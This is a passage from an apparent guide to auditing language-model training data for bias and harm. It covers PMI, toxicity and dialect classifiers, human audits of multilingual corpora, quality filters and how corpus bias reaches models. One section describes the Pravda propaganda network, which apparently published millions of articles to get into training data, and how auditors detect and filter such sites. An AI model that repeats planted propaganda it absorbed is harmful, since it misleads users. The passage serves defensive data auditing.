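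PMI is also unreliable for rare words. If "doula" occurs in two windows of the invented corpus and one of them contains "she", that single sentence gives it a PMI of 3.3, higher than for "nurse". If two words never occur together, their PMI is the logarithm of zero, which is undefined. Yahia and colleagues avoid this by adding one to every count. They compare pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "lazy" and "diligent" in a sentence about Italy, and count how often each word occurs within 40 words of "Italy". When they subtract one PMI from the other, the size of the corpus and the frequency of "Italy" cancel out, but the frequencies of "lazy" and "diligent" do not. Adding one also has a larger effect on small counts, so they adjust their results for word frequency.

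Raw counts and PMI can disagree on real data. The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) reports that masculine pronouns appear with stereotypically male occupations 702 times in GAP, a collection of passages with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. Although this count suggests a strong association, these occupations were the only category with a negative average PMI, at −0.08, slightly below the zero expected by chance.

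A total for a whole corpus can mislead in a similar way. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) examined 2.1 million examples from the post-training of OLMo 3. Female words such as "she" and "woman" outnumbered male ones by 7.7% overall, but when the researchers looked at mentions of 15 occupations, they found that most of these occupations were mainly associated with men.

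To get that second result, they used a classifier to guess the gender of each person mentioned. Auditors often have to guess group membership from names, titles or pronouns, and names are unreliable. Andrea, for example, is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's name in Germany. Gadhia and colleagues used a second classifier for stories written by the models, and tested it on 9,600 stories whose subject had a stated gender. It was right for 90.5%, wrong for 5.5% and undecided for 4.0%. Counting pronouns would have been worse, because 15.9% of the stories were in the first person and had no gendered pronouns.

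An error rate of 5% may be tolerable when two groups are similar in size, but not when one is a small minority. Suppose 2% of the people in a corpus belong to some group, and a classifier recognises 90% of them but also wrongly assigns 5% of everyone else to the group. Then nearly three in four of the people it puts in the group do not belong there, and any association measured for the group mostly reflects people outside it.

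Sentiment scores, which rate how positive a sentence sounds, can also be unreliable. Elazar and colleagues averaged the scores of all sentences that contained a group term. Most terms came out neutral or slightly positive, but "black" had more negative scores in every corpus they tested. An earlier analysis of the Pile had found most terms slightly negative. Elazar and colleagues think the results differ because the earlier team scored only the words that most often appeared near each term. A finding whose sign depends on such a choice is weak evidence unless several methods agree.

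A more experimental approach is to train a small model on the corpus and examine the model's internal features. Mahran and Simbeck (2025), in *GPT and Prejudice*, did this with 37 novels by women, mostly from the nineteenth century, and found features that responded to themes such as gender, family and marriage. This method could in principle detect associations that no word list contains. But the novels total 7.6 million tokens, while OLMoTrace searches about 600,000 times as many, and the researchers still had to choose the eleven themes in advance.

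### Scoring for toxicity and dialect

Auditors look for abusive text with word lists or with classifiers, and the two often disagree. Elazar and colleagues used both, and counted a document as toxic if it contained a single listed term or a single sentence that the classifier flagged:

| Corpus | Main content | Flagged by word list | Flagged by classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | Filtered web pages | 0.01% | 5.75% |
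| The Pile | Web pages, books, papers, code | 7.67% | 8.27% |
| OpenWebText | Web pages shared on Reddit | 13.8% | 16.47% |
| peS2o | Scientific papers | 17.0% | 9.56% |

C4 looks clean by the word list because its makers had already removed pages using a similar list. The classifier still flagged one document in 17. The word list flags the largest share of documents in peS2o, a corpus of scientific papers. One likely reason is that medical and social research has to name body parts, sexual acts and slurs. The other is length. The average document in peS2o is about thirteen times as long as one in C4, so it has many more chances to contain a listed word. Reporting only the share of flagged documents therefore makes a corpus of long documents look more toxic. Per token, peS2o has less than half as many offensive terms as the Pile.

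Classifiers can use context, but they also learn the prejudices of whoever labelled their training examples. The review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, in which models trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive. The human labellers contributed to this bias, as they rated fewer such tweets as offensive when they knew the likely dialect. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found the same kind of bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets. A classifier can also wrongly flag text that names a group if its training examples mention that group mostly in abuse.

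Dialect labels are also guesses. To compare how a classifier treats two dialects, *How AI Fails* (2025) used tweets that came with a model's estimate of the writer's demographic group, and kept only those with an estimate above 80%. This gives clean test sets of 10,000 tweets each, but it probably limits the test to the most distinctive writing and leaves out the many people who mix dialects.

Reclaimed words, insults that a community has adopted for itself, cause similar errors. *SLAyiNG* (2025) collects harmless examples of queer slang. The hate-speech filter from Dolma, an open training corpus, flagged 7.81% of them, and a second classifier, HateBERT, flagged 31.16%. Both also flagged expressions that are not slurs. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) compared the scores of Google's Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer, with the judgments of community members. Where they disagreed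 most, the API tended to give high scores to repeated slurs even when the writer was quoting someone else's abuse, and it missed innocent meanings, such as a word's British slang sense of "cigarette".

Better instructions may help, but they cannot make up for missing information about the writer. In *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), the researchers told a language model to assume that the writer belonged to the community in question when judging whether a slur was reclaimed or derogatory. A crawled web page rarely shows whether the writer does.

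Errors like these can make groups appear to differ when they don't. Suppose 3% of the pages from each of two communities are abusive, and a scorer catches 70% of the abuse in both. If it wrongly flags 2% of the harmless pages from the first community and 8% from the second, it will flag about 4% of the first community's pages and 10% of the second's. The auditor can correct for this only with a separate set of human judgments for each community.

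Newer language models may be better scorers. In *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias*, Majumdar, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether they could identify which groups an English passage targeted. But they found persistent gaps in performance between groups, and the models were weak on passages that targeted several groups at once.

### Having people read the text

The audit by Kreutzer and colleagues best demonstrates what human readers can find. They recruited 51 volunteers, who together knew roughly 70 languages well, to examine five public datasets taken from the web. The volunteers read 100 random lines for each language in each dataset, or every line if there were fewer than 100. Each line had one reader, who marked it as correct, in the wrong language, or not language at all. In the three datasets that pair sentences with translations, mistranslations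 also counted as errors.

Of the 205 language collections checked, 15 had no correct lines in the sample, and 87 were less than half usable. Much of the "Shona" in mC4 was actually Kinyarwanda, and much of the "Hawaiian" was Twi, a language of Ghana. For 11 languages in CCAligned, more than 10% of the sampled text was pornographic.

Nobody had reported most of these problems, although people had been training models on the datasets for some time. The averages help to explain why:

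| Dataset | Collections checked | Less than half usable | Usable lines, all languages equal | Usable lines, weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 65 | 44 | 29% | 54% |
| ParaCrawl | 21 | 4 | 76% | 83% |
| WikiMatrix | 20 | 19 | 24% | 51% |
| OSCAR | 51 | 11 | 87% | 99% |
| mC4 | 48 | 9 | 72% | 93% |

When its languages are weighted by size, OSCAR looks nearly perfect, mainly because 43% of its sentences are English. A developer who checked only the overall figure would miss the languages that have no usable text.

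The audit also took little work. An English speaker could check 100 good English lines in under two minutes, while someone using a dictionary for an unfamiliar language might need two hours. Readers who did not know a language were fairly good at telling usable lines from unusable ones, agreeing with proficient readers 79% of the time on a subset of CCAligned. They could therefore spot a collection full of product codes, but not one full of clumsy translations.

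The team concentrated on the smallest collections, so 87 out of 205 is not an estimate for all languages. It also asked readers to be lenient, so the quality figures are optimistic. By the 3/n rule, a corpus could still contain up to about 3% good text even if a sample of 100 lines had no correct ones. The audit dates from 2021, so newer corpora may be cleaner. It measured whether text was usable and hardly examined how the text portrayed people. But a model cannot represent Shona speakers fairly if the text labelled Shona in its training data is Kinyarwanda, so a check like this should come before any count of stereotypes.

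### Sites built to plant propaganda

Some publishers appear to write text for web crawlers to collect. In February 2024 the French government agency VIGINUM exposed Portal Kombat (also called the Pravda network), a group of more than 190 websites spreading pro-Russian propaganda across Europe. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) summarises what investigators have found since. The network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently mainly to get them into the training data of language models rather than to reach human readers. An audit of ten chatbots found that they repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their responses. This does not prove that the articles had reached any training corpus, because a chatbot with web search can also find them while answering.

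If the network had 190 sites, its 3.6 million articles a year come to about 50 per site per day, far more than a small newsroom could write. An auditor can look for domains that publish at such a rate, attract few links or readers, and carry the same articles as one another or as known state outlets. After finding one planted article, the auditor may find the others by searching for the exact wording of an unusual sentence in it. None of these signs is conclusive, since ordinary spam sites and news agencies' customers also share text.

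Bergmanis and colleagues filtered the training data for TildeOpen, a model for 34 European languages, in two steps. First they removed sites on public and custom blocklists, including Russian outlets under EU sanctions and the Pravda network. They still found a lot of anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text, so they used software to sort the Russian documents into 200 clusters of related words and dropped every cluster whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This second step removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

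The blocklists are easy to defend, and the team regarded removing the sanctioned outlets as a legal duty. The second step is much cruder, because a cluster of words identifies a text's topic but not its opinion. It would remove a Russian-language advice page for gay teenagers along with a tirade against them, and an independent historian's work along with a propagandist's. Bergmanis and colleagues argue that the scale of Russian manipulation justifies special treatment of Russian text. They may be right, but the method probably also makes the model's Russian less representative of the people the propaganda attacks.

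Reading pages for their position is slower and more precise. *SWARM* (2026) collects web pages that search engines returned for 20 Russian propaganda narratives, in nine languages, using both neutral and slanted search terms. Human annotators marked each page as supporting the narrative or not. Only 15% of the pages in the released set came from domains on a blocklist of Russian propaganda, and 9% had Russian .ru addresses. The set includes pages that do not support the narratives, so the other 85% may not all be propaganda that the blocklist missed. Still, most of the pages could not be flagged by address alone, so someone had to read the text.

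### Reporting the uncertainty

An audit should report each result with its margin of error. If readers find that 240 of 300 sampled pages labeled Hausa are in Hausa, the best estimate of the label's accuracy is 80%, and the true figure probably lies between 75% and 84%. The audit should also report its word lists, window size and sampling method, and the error rate of every classifier for each group, so that others can repeat the work or dispute it.

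Reading even 100 hits can greatly change an automatic count. Elazar and colleagues searched LAION's English captions for phone numbers and got 14.7 million matches. When they checked a sample by hand, only 7% were phone numbers, which reduced the estimate to about one million. The same check would work for a search based on a list of slurs, but it only reveals false alarms. To estimate how many cases the search missed, the auditor also has to read pages it did not flag, which is much slower when the cases are rare. Elazar and colleagues did not manage to estimate how many phone numbers their search had missed.

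## Checking what the filters remove

An auditor cannot find out what the filters removed by searching the finished corpus. If the corpus has hardly any pages about childbirth in northern Nigeria, perhaps few people wrote about it, or perhaps a filter deleted what they wrote. The auditor can only tell by looking at the rejected pages. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, read 55 technical reports on language models and found that most developers had not released the code needed to repeat their filtering. Researchers have therefore rebuilt well-known filters from published descriptions and run them on text whose writers or subjects they know something about.

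### How the main filters work

The simplest filters are rules about the form of a page. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules behind C4, which Google made by filtering one month of Common Crawl. They removed every line that had fewer than three words or no closing punctuation, and every page with fewer than five sentences. Many developers have since used the rules DeepMind wrote for its Gopher model. These limit length, repetition and symbols, and require common English words such as "the" and "with".

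Such rules treat full sentences and paragraphs as a sign of good writing. They remove a lot of menus and spam, but they can also remove poems, recipes and pages of formulas. Reflection, an AI company, tested the Gopher rules while preparing data for its Beam model. At their usual settings, the rules would have removed about 1.8 trillion tokens, or 80–88% of the web text on mathematics, code and science that the company had decided to keep (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

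Language identification programs estimate the probability that a page is in a given language, and the developer chooses a cut-off. C4's makers required a 99% probability of English, while Meta required only 50% for its first Llama model. Either way, the developer assumes that each page is in one language, which is not true of the midwife's pages.

A blocklist treats a word as equally objectionable wherever it appears. C4's list was first used to stop a search engine from suggesting rude words as people typed, which was sensible because a missing suggestion does little harm. C4's filter used the list to delete every page containing a listed word.

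Training a quality classifier takes two sets of text: one that the developer considers good, and one drawn at random from the web. For GPT-3, OpenAI's good set included Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had shared. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that an ideal classifier of this kind would give page x the score

s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

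Here p_good(x) and p_web(x) are the probabilities of finding such a page in the good set and in the web sample. Suppose two writing styles each make up 2% of the good set, but one makes up 1% of the web sample and the other 8%. The first style scores 2/(2 + 1), or 0.67, and the second scores 2/(2 + 8), or 0.2. A page can therefore get a low score because its style is common on the web, even if the good set has plenty of similar text.

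Developers still use this method, but they have changed the good set. For DCLM, an open corpus, it consisted of OpenHermes 2.5, a set of instructions and answers written largely by language models, and ELI5, a collection of simple explanations from Reddit. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI used the same two sources for Dolma 3, the corpus behind its Olmo 3 models, and added two collections of chatbot conversations. Developers used to assume that good text resembles an encyclopedia or a book, but they now look for something closer to a helpful answer from a chatbot.

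### Classifiers that learn from a language model's labels

Many developers now use a language model to filter pages for quality. They write a scoring guide, have a large model score a sample of pages, and train a small classifier to predict scores for the rest. FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb selected for educational content, helped to popularise this approach.

The small classifier is necessary because larger models are too slow. For a Turkish corpus, *MoganBert-TR* (2026) describes a medium-sized classifier that handled about 97 pages per second. The developers used its roughly 480,000 decisions to train a much simpler one, which handled 8,880 per second. At those speeds, 10 billion pages would take more than three years with the first classifier and 13 days with the second.

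The simple classifier made the same decision as its teacher on 94.4% of new pages. This shows that it copied the teacher well, but doesn't show that the teacher was right. On a scale from 0 to 5, the teacher had matched the language model's scores exactly for only 70.7% of pages, though it was within one point for 93.9%. Those scores came from one model using one team's guide. If the guide makes the scores too low for a kind of writing, the classifier will repeat that error billions of times.

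Quality classifiers are also built on different ideas of quality. Reflection's team trained one on several hundred thousand pages that a language model had labelled, and compared it with the classifiers from DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. One test used a small set of deliberately difficult pages, such as well-written ones on taboo subjects, and measured AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random good page above a random bad one. Guessing would get 0.5. FineWeb-Edu's classifier got 0.52, DCLM's 0.65 and Reflection's 0.91. Reflection had picked the pages and decided which were good, so its classifier had an advantage. Still, FineWeb-Edu's classifier, which many developers rely on, did hardly better than guessing when judged by Reflection's idea of quality. A frank page about pregnancy could easily pass one of these filters and fail another.

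*Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reports that multilingual classifiers derived from English ones worked as well as those built for many languages from the start, without adding a bias towards English. But the scores shifted for languages that were not in the classifiers' training data. A developer who used the same cut-off for every language could therefore remove a much larger share of one than of another, so setting a separate cut-off for each would be safer.

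### How much text the filters keep

Each percentage below is the share of the text reaching that step that the developer kept:

| Corpus | Step | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| C4 (English) | Rules and removal of duplicates | 36% of pages |
| C4 (English) | Blocklist of words | 92% of pages, 79% of tokens |
| Dolma 3 (web pages) | Blocklist of addresses, rules, English only | 15% of pages |
| Dolma 3 (web pages) | Removal of duplicates | 25% of pages |
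| Dolma 3 (web pages) | Selection by topic and quality | 33% of pages |
| Beam (English web) | Removal of near-duplicates | 47% of tokens |
| Beam (English web) | Rules | 32% of tokens |
| Beam (English web) | Quality classifier | 45% of tokens |

Dolma 3's makers started with 252.6 billion web pages and used about 3.2 billion, or 1.2%. Many of the discarded pages were copies, so the share of people's writing that was lost is smaller than 98.8%. But even after near-duplicates had been removed from Beam's English text, the filtering rules alone removed over two-thirds of what remained. That is more than the quality classifier removed, so an audit that covers only the classifier would miss the larger cut.

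The two figures for C4's blocklist differ because the removed pages were longer, averaging about 1,400 tokens compared with about 430 for the pages that remained.

### What C4's blocklist removed

Dodge and colleagues produced versions of C4 with and without the blocklist, so they could examine what it had removed. They sorted a random sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters were largely sexual, and they held 31% of the pages. Other clusters were about science, medicine, law and politics.

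The researchers then used PMI to compare mentions of different groups, and found that pages mentioning a sexual orientation were more likely to be rejected than pages mentioning a race or ethnicity. The researchers read 50 of the rejected pages containing "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Most of the rejected pages were therefore ones C4's makers had meant to remove, but a large minority, including pages about same-sex marriage, were rejected by mistake.

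For dialect, they used a model trained on 60 million tweets with known locations, which estimates how closely a text matches the English typical of different American groups:

| Most likely variety of English | Pages removed by the blocklist | Share of the finished C4 |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

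The gap in removal rates is very large, but the blocklist was not the main reason African American English was so scarce. Without the blocklist, the dialect's share would still have been only about 0.11%. The rest of the shortage must come from the crawl, the other filters or the dialect model itself. A model trained on tweets probably recognises the dialect only on very informal web pages, which are also more likely to contain swear words, so the 42% removal rate may be too high for the dialect as a whole.

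*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) applied C4's blocklist and three other filters to sentences from a 2024 crawl. Among the 72,659 sentences that at least one filter flagged, the blocklist flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. It flagged 61.4% of those mentioning women and 47.3% of those mentioning men. Because the comparison leaves out sentences that no filter flagged, these percentages partly reflect which filter flagged a sentence, and they are higher than the blocklist's removal rates for all sentences about each group.

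Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed, so the error rate for typical text may be lower. Dolma's toxicity classifier flagged, for example, a sentence explaining how to examine a wart. The midwife's answers would often risk being flagged too.

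Dodge and colleagues advised developers not to use word blocklists at all. Dolma 3's makers instead block the web addresses of known spam and adult sites and remove pages that contain common spam phrases. Blocking by address doesn't remove a medical page for using the word "sex", but one wrong entry in the list can remove an entire site.

### Whose writing passes a quality filter

OpenAI did not release GPT-3's quality filter, so Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description for *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022). They ran their copy on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. School newspapers suit this test because the writers are similar in age and cover similar subjects, and public statistics describe the area around each school.

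Articles from richer, more urban and better-educated areas got higher scores on average. The differences were modest in a regression on 968 schools that controlled for the other factors. The expected score was about 7 percentage points lower in a completely rural county than in a completely urban one, and one point higher where the median home value was twice as high. Together, the factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

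Subject and style mattered more. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Writing in the first or second person lowered the score by 5 points, while doubling an article's length raised it by 9. A short answer that calls the reader "you" would therefore score lower for both its length and its use of the second person, even if it were accurate.

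The filter's score had little to do with other standards of good writing. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference in scores between reliable and unreliable news outlets. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than Pulitzer-winning fiction and non-fiction, and lower even than fan fiction. For 12,100 essays from an English test, the essay question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' marks did. The score mostly reflected news-like subjects and a formal style.

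In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) extended this work to 10.3 million websites and ten filters. They chose sites with an "about" page, used it to find the owner's interests, occupation and country, and ran the filters on another page from the same site. This avoided guessing a writer's background from the text being filtered. When they simulated removing the lowest-scoring 10% of pages, their version of the GPT-3 filter removed 33% of home inspectors' pages and 24% of estate agents' pages. When they kept only the top 10%, 38% of news correspondents' pages remained.

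CLD2, a widely used language identification program, was 2.4 times as likely to remove an English page from East Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some pages contained foreign names that the program mistook for another language, and others gave the same information in two languages. Asian sites still had the lowest English scores after the researchers controlled for topic and length.

Some results contradicted the expected pattern of privilege. Pages by individuals did better than pages by organisations, perhaps because many companies' pages are little more than product lists. The researchers found no significant link between a country's wealth and its scores, and only a weak one between an occupation's prestige and its scores. Topic generally affected the quality classifiers' scores more than the writer's identity or location did. Lucy and colleagues tested each filter separately and only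 on pages that were probably in English, so the study does not cover the combined effect of several filters or the removal of pages in other languages.

Some of the ten filters, such as the copies of those used for GPT-3, the Pile and the first Llama model, are now mainly of historical interest, but others are still in use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes Gopher-style rules as common, and both Reflection and the Allen Institute use fastText, one of the four language identification programs in the study. Dolma 3's makers also rank pages with a quality classifier, but separately within each of 24 topics. A home inspector's page is then ranked only against pages on similar subjects, which should remove much of the topic bias that Lucy and colleagues found. Ranking within topics does not help someone who writes in dialect about the same subject as a professional journalist.

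Slang may be affected in the same way. *SLAyiNG* compares how well OLMo models predict examples of queer slang with the scores filters give those examples. The models did worse on terms with low quality scores, while toxicity scores made no significant difference. Quality filters may therefore be removing more of this slang than toxicity filters do, but the evidence is tentative because slang with low quality scores may simply be harder to predict.

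### Low quality is not the same as harmful

Stranisci and Hardmeier tested whether quality filters remove abuse along with bad writing, using five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from an August 2024 crawl. They looked for sentences naming people listed in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, and ran seven filters on them: two blocklists, three toxicity classifiers, and two quality classifiers modelled on published ones.

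The quality classifier trained on pages shared on Reddit kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of those that the blocklists or toxicity classifiers had flagged as harmful. It therefore removed fewer flagged sentences than deleting the same number of sentences at random would have. The classifier trained on Wikipedia had the same fault, keeping 85% of all sentences and about 90% of the flagged ones.

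This may be because many flagged sentences came from news and entertainment articles, which resemble what people share on Reddit. The blocklists and toxicity classifiers also make mistakes, so some of the surviving sentences were probably harmless. And people with a Wikidata entry are mostly public figures, so the results may not hold for text about other people. Even so, developers can't assume that a quality filter will also remove hate speech.

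The filters also differed in whom they removed. C4's blocklist removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Among Western women, the blocklist and the other harm filters most often removed mentions of pornographic actors, so part of this gap comes from the kind of text the list targets. The Reddit-based classifier removed a larger share of mentions of Western men (44.6%) than of Western women (33.1%). Because filters can have opposite effects, testing one is not enough to predict the effect of a whole set.

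### How small differences add up

Differences between groups can grow when a developer applies several filters in a row. Suppose a group writes 5% of 1,000,000 pages, and a filter keeps 12% of its pages and 20% of everyone else's. A second filter then does the same to the pages that are left:

| | Group's pages | Other pages | Group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 50,000 | 950,000 | 5.0% |
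| After one filter | 6,000 | 190,000 | 3.1% |
| After two filters | 720 | 38,000 | 1.9% |

The filter's removal rates of 88% and 80% do not look very different. What determines the group's share is the ratio of the rates at which the filter keeps pages, 12/20, or 0.6. After n such filters,

odds after = odds before × 0.6ⁿ

where the odds are the group's pages divided by all the others. When a filter removes most of the text, it is therefore better to compare how much it keeps from each group. C4's blocklist kept 58% of pages in African American English and 93.8% of those in White-aligned English. The ratio is 0.62, so a mild-looking strict filter can do as much to a group's share as C4's notorious blocklist.

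In practice, the second filter will often do less damage than in this example. If both filters react to the same feature, such as informal spelling, the first will already have removed most of the pages that the second would reject. Two filters with opposite biases can also partly cancel out. However, repeating high-scoring pages acts much like another filter. In Dolma 3, some of the best-scoring pages appear up to seven times, so a group with few pages in the top tier loses more of its share.

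*Who's in and who's out?* examined the standard filter for CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion images with captions. The filter keeps the 30% of pairs whose image and caption match best according to CLIP, a model from OpenAI. It found that some groups that were already scarce in the collection lost a larger share of their entries than common groups did. The filter also removed entries about LGBTQ+ people at a higher rate.

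### What benchmark scores leave out

Developers generally choose filters by testing them, and filtered data generally makes better models. A developer who gave up filtering would have a worse product and higher computing costs. Nait Saada and colleagues trained small models on increasingly selective data and measured their accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Accuracy rose with stricter filtering for most of the definitions of good text they tried. Reflection reports that its baseline method would have needed 35% more computation, on average, to produce models that predict text as well as those trained on data chosen by its classifier.

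A test can only detect the loss of something it measures. *Olmo 3* describes a set of 43 tasks for choosing data, with priority given to science, medicine, mathematics and code. None of its main reported scores measures whether the model understands a dialect or describes social groups fairly. A filter could remove nearly all the African American English from the corpus without lowering any of those scores.

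The choice of tests also shapes the corpus. When the Olmo team changed its tests to emphasise question answering, mathematics or coding, its method for choosing the mix of topics produced a different mix each time. Nait Saada and colleagues got their best ARC-Easy results by using ARC-Easy's own questions as the good text. With some other choices of good text, a model trained on strictly filtered data was worse at predicting that text than a model trained on unfiltered data, even as its test scores rose. Higher scores therefore do not prove that a filter has selected generally better writing.

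Even among the tasks that developers do measure, the average score can rise while some scores fall. The Olmo team's preferred mixture of web topics improved the average result but made the model worse on 13 of 54 tasks. The losses were small, and the team could see them because it had a test for each task. Similarly, because Reflection wanted a model that was good at mathematics, it discovered how much mathematics the Gopher rules removed.

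Developers could do the same for dialects and communities. They could keep some text from each out of training and measure how well models trained with different filters predict it. This would take little work, because nobody has to write questions or mark answers. It would not show whether a filter makes the model's stereotypes better or worse, so developers would have to test for that separately.

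### How to check a filter

1. Keep the rejected pages, or a random 1% of them if storage is short. Record which filter removed each page and what score it had.
2. Draw a random sample of pages for each group of interest from the text as it was before filtering, and note which pages the filter removed. With 300 pages per group, a gap as large as the one between 12% and 20% will usually show up.
3. Compare the removal rates by group, then again within each topic. If a gap disappears within topics, the filter is mostly reacting to the subject.
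4. Have people who know the language or community read the rejected pages, and some of the accepted ones.
5. Move the threshold, change the rule or take a word off the blocklist, and read the pages whose outcome changes.
6. Repeat the comparison, first for that filter and then for the whole series.

Stranisci and colleagues asked their readers what harm could come from keeping a text and what harm could come from removing it. For step 4, these questions are more useful than asking only whether the text is toxic, because a testimony about abuse may be unpleasant to read and still worth keeping. Several people should read each page, since the two students in that study disagreed on 15% of the sentences.

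Lowering a threshold usually lets in more spam as well as more good pages, so the developer has to look at both. If a lower threshold brings back 1,000 pages from a small community along with 50,000 pages of advertising, it would be better to find out what the 1,000 pages have in common and write an exception for them. For example, if they are short answers to readers' questions, the developer could lower the minimum length for pages in that format.

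Some developers already do much of this work. For each rule it considered, Reflection's team read examples of what the rule would remove and keep, and sometimes adjusted the threshold or chose a different rule. The team was checking whether the rules removed good text, not whether they removed text by or about particular groups, but the same samples could be used for both. The main extra work would be finding out who wrote the pages or whom they describe. Lucy and colleagues' method already does part of that automatically for sites with an "about" page.

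## Tracing bias from the corpus into the model

A skew in a corpus affects users only if the model learns it. The model is likely to do so, because associations between words help it predict the next token.

### Why prediction picks up associations

Suppose that in some corpus the phrase "the nurse said that" comes before "she" 80 times, before "he" 20 times, and before nothing else. If the model gives "she" a probability of q and "he" the rest, the average training penalty (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual word) is

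−0.8 log₂ q − 0.2 log₂(1 − q)

A model that gives each pronoun a probability of 50% has an average penalty of 1 bit. The penalty is lowest, at 0.72 bits, when the model gives the more common pronoun 80%, which is its share in the corpus, and rises to 0.92 bits at 95%. Training therefore pushes the model towards the proportion in the corpus but not past it, and a model that treated the pronouns equally would predict this text less well.

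Real models use the same parameters for many phrases rather than storing a separate proportion for each, so whatever training teaches a model about nurses also affects its sentences about midwives. This is how a model can express a stereotype in a sentence nobody has written before. It may also explain why models do badly on groups with little training text, because predictions about those groups depend more on patterns from groups with more text.

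Showing that this happens in practice is harder. The weakest evidence is a correlation between associations in the corpus and those in the model. Comparing models trained on different data recipes gives stronger evidence, because it shows what happens when the corpus changes. Controlled retraining is the most convincing, because researchers change one property of the text, such as its political slant, and keep everything else as similar as they can.

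### When the bias appears

Yahia and colleagues tested over 780 checkpoints of open models, mostly from the OLMo 2 and Pythia families. Ten of the models differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training text. The set also included 25 models trained on different data recipes.

They used two benchmarks made of paired sentences. A pair in CrowS-Pairs, for example, says that either old people or young people can't learn new tricks. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, after an adjustment for length:

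bias score = (1/N) Σ 1[ log P(stereotyped)/bytes > log P(other)/bytes ]

N is the number of pairs, and the bracket counts as 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't. A score of 50% is supposed to be neutral. The CrowS-Pairs scores for OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, show how early the change comes:

| Type of bias | Pairs | Untrained | After 6.82% of pretraining | End of pretraining | After post-training |
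|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,677 | 46.1% | 58.1% | 59.7% | 59.7% |
| Race | 508 | 52.6% | 58.5% | 59.5% | 56.3% |
| Gender | 320 | 56.9% | 63.4% | 64.7% | 65.6% |
| Religion | 111 | 20.7% | 43.2% | 43.2% | 44.1% |
| Disability | 65 | 52.3% | 75.4% | 75.4% | 70.8% |

The overall score rose by 12 points in the first 6.82% of pretraining and by less than 2 points in the rest. Nearly two-thirds of the total rise came even earlier, in the first 21 billion of the model's 4 trillion tokens. Scores also rose early in the pretraining of Pythia and of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2.

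Yahia and colleagues suggest that stereotypes are frequent patterns of words, so a model learns them along with the rest of the language. Consistent with this, the overall bias score and a measure of how well the model predicts the last word of a passage correlated at 0.90 across the 40 pretraining checkpoints. The correlation is weak support, because any two quantities that rise quickly and then level off will correlate. The model's language ability also kept improving after the bias score had nearly stopped rising.

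Changes in the table's scores are easier to interpret than their levels, because neither 50% nor the untrained score is a reliable zero point. A model with random parameters has learned no stereotypes, so its 20.7% for religion must come from the sentences themselves, perhaps from how the software splits the names of religions into tokens. The score more than doubled during training, to 43.2%, but that final figure on its own looks like a slight lean against religious stereotypes.

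### Correlations between corpus and model

To test whether the models' bias matched the corpus, Yahia and colleagues ranked the sentence pairs twice, first by the difference in PMI between the stereotyped word and the alternative in samples of the models' training text, and then by how strongly the model preferred the stereotype. They used regression to remove the variation in both rankings that word frequency and sentence length could explain, then correlated the remainders (a partial Spearman correlation).

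The untrained models showed no positive correlation. From step 2,000 onward, both OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B showed one on both benchmarks, and in OLMo it persisted through post-training. If the correlation came only from the wording of the test sentences, the untrained models should have shown it too. PMI may still be a proxy for some other feature of the text, such as which topics appear together.

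The same approach works for missing representation. In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) studied how OLMo-7B describes people from 110 cultures. They gave the model openings such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat", collected 300 completions on food and 300 on clothing for each culture, and extracted the items mentioned.

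Their method, MEMOED, then searches Dolma, the model's training corpus, for documents that mention each item. It calculates the share of these documents that also mention the culture near the item and are mainly about that culture. If this share is far higher for one culture than for the others that the model linked to the item (2.6 standard deviations above the average), MEMOED treats the association as memorised. It classifies biryani as a memorised association for India, but does not link roast turkey to any particular culture.

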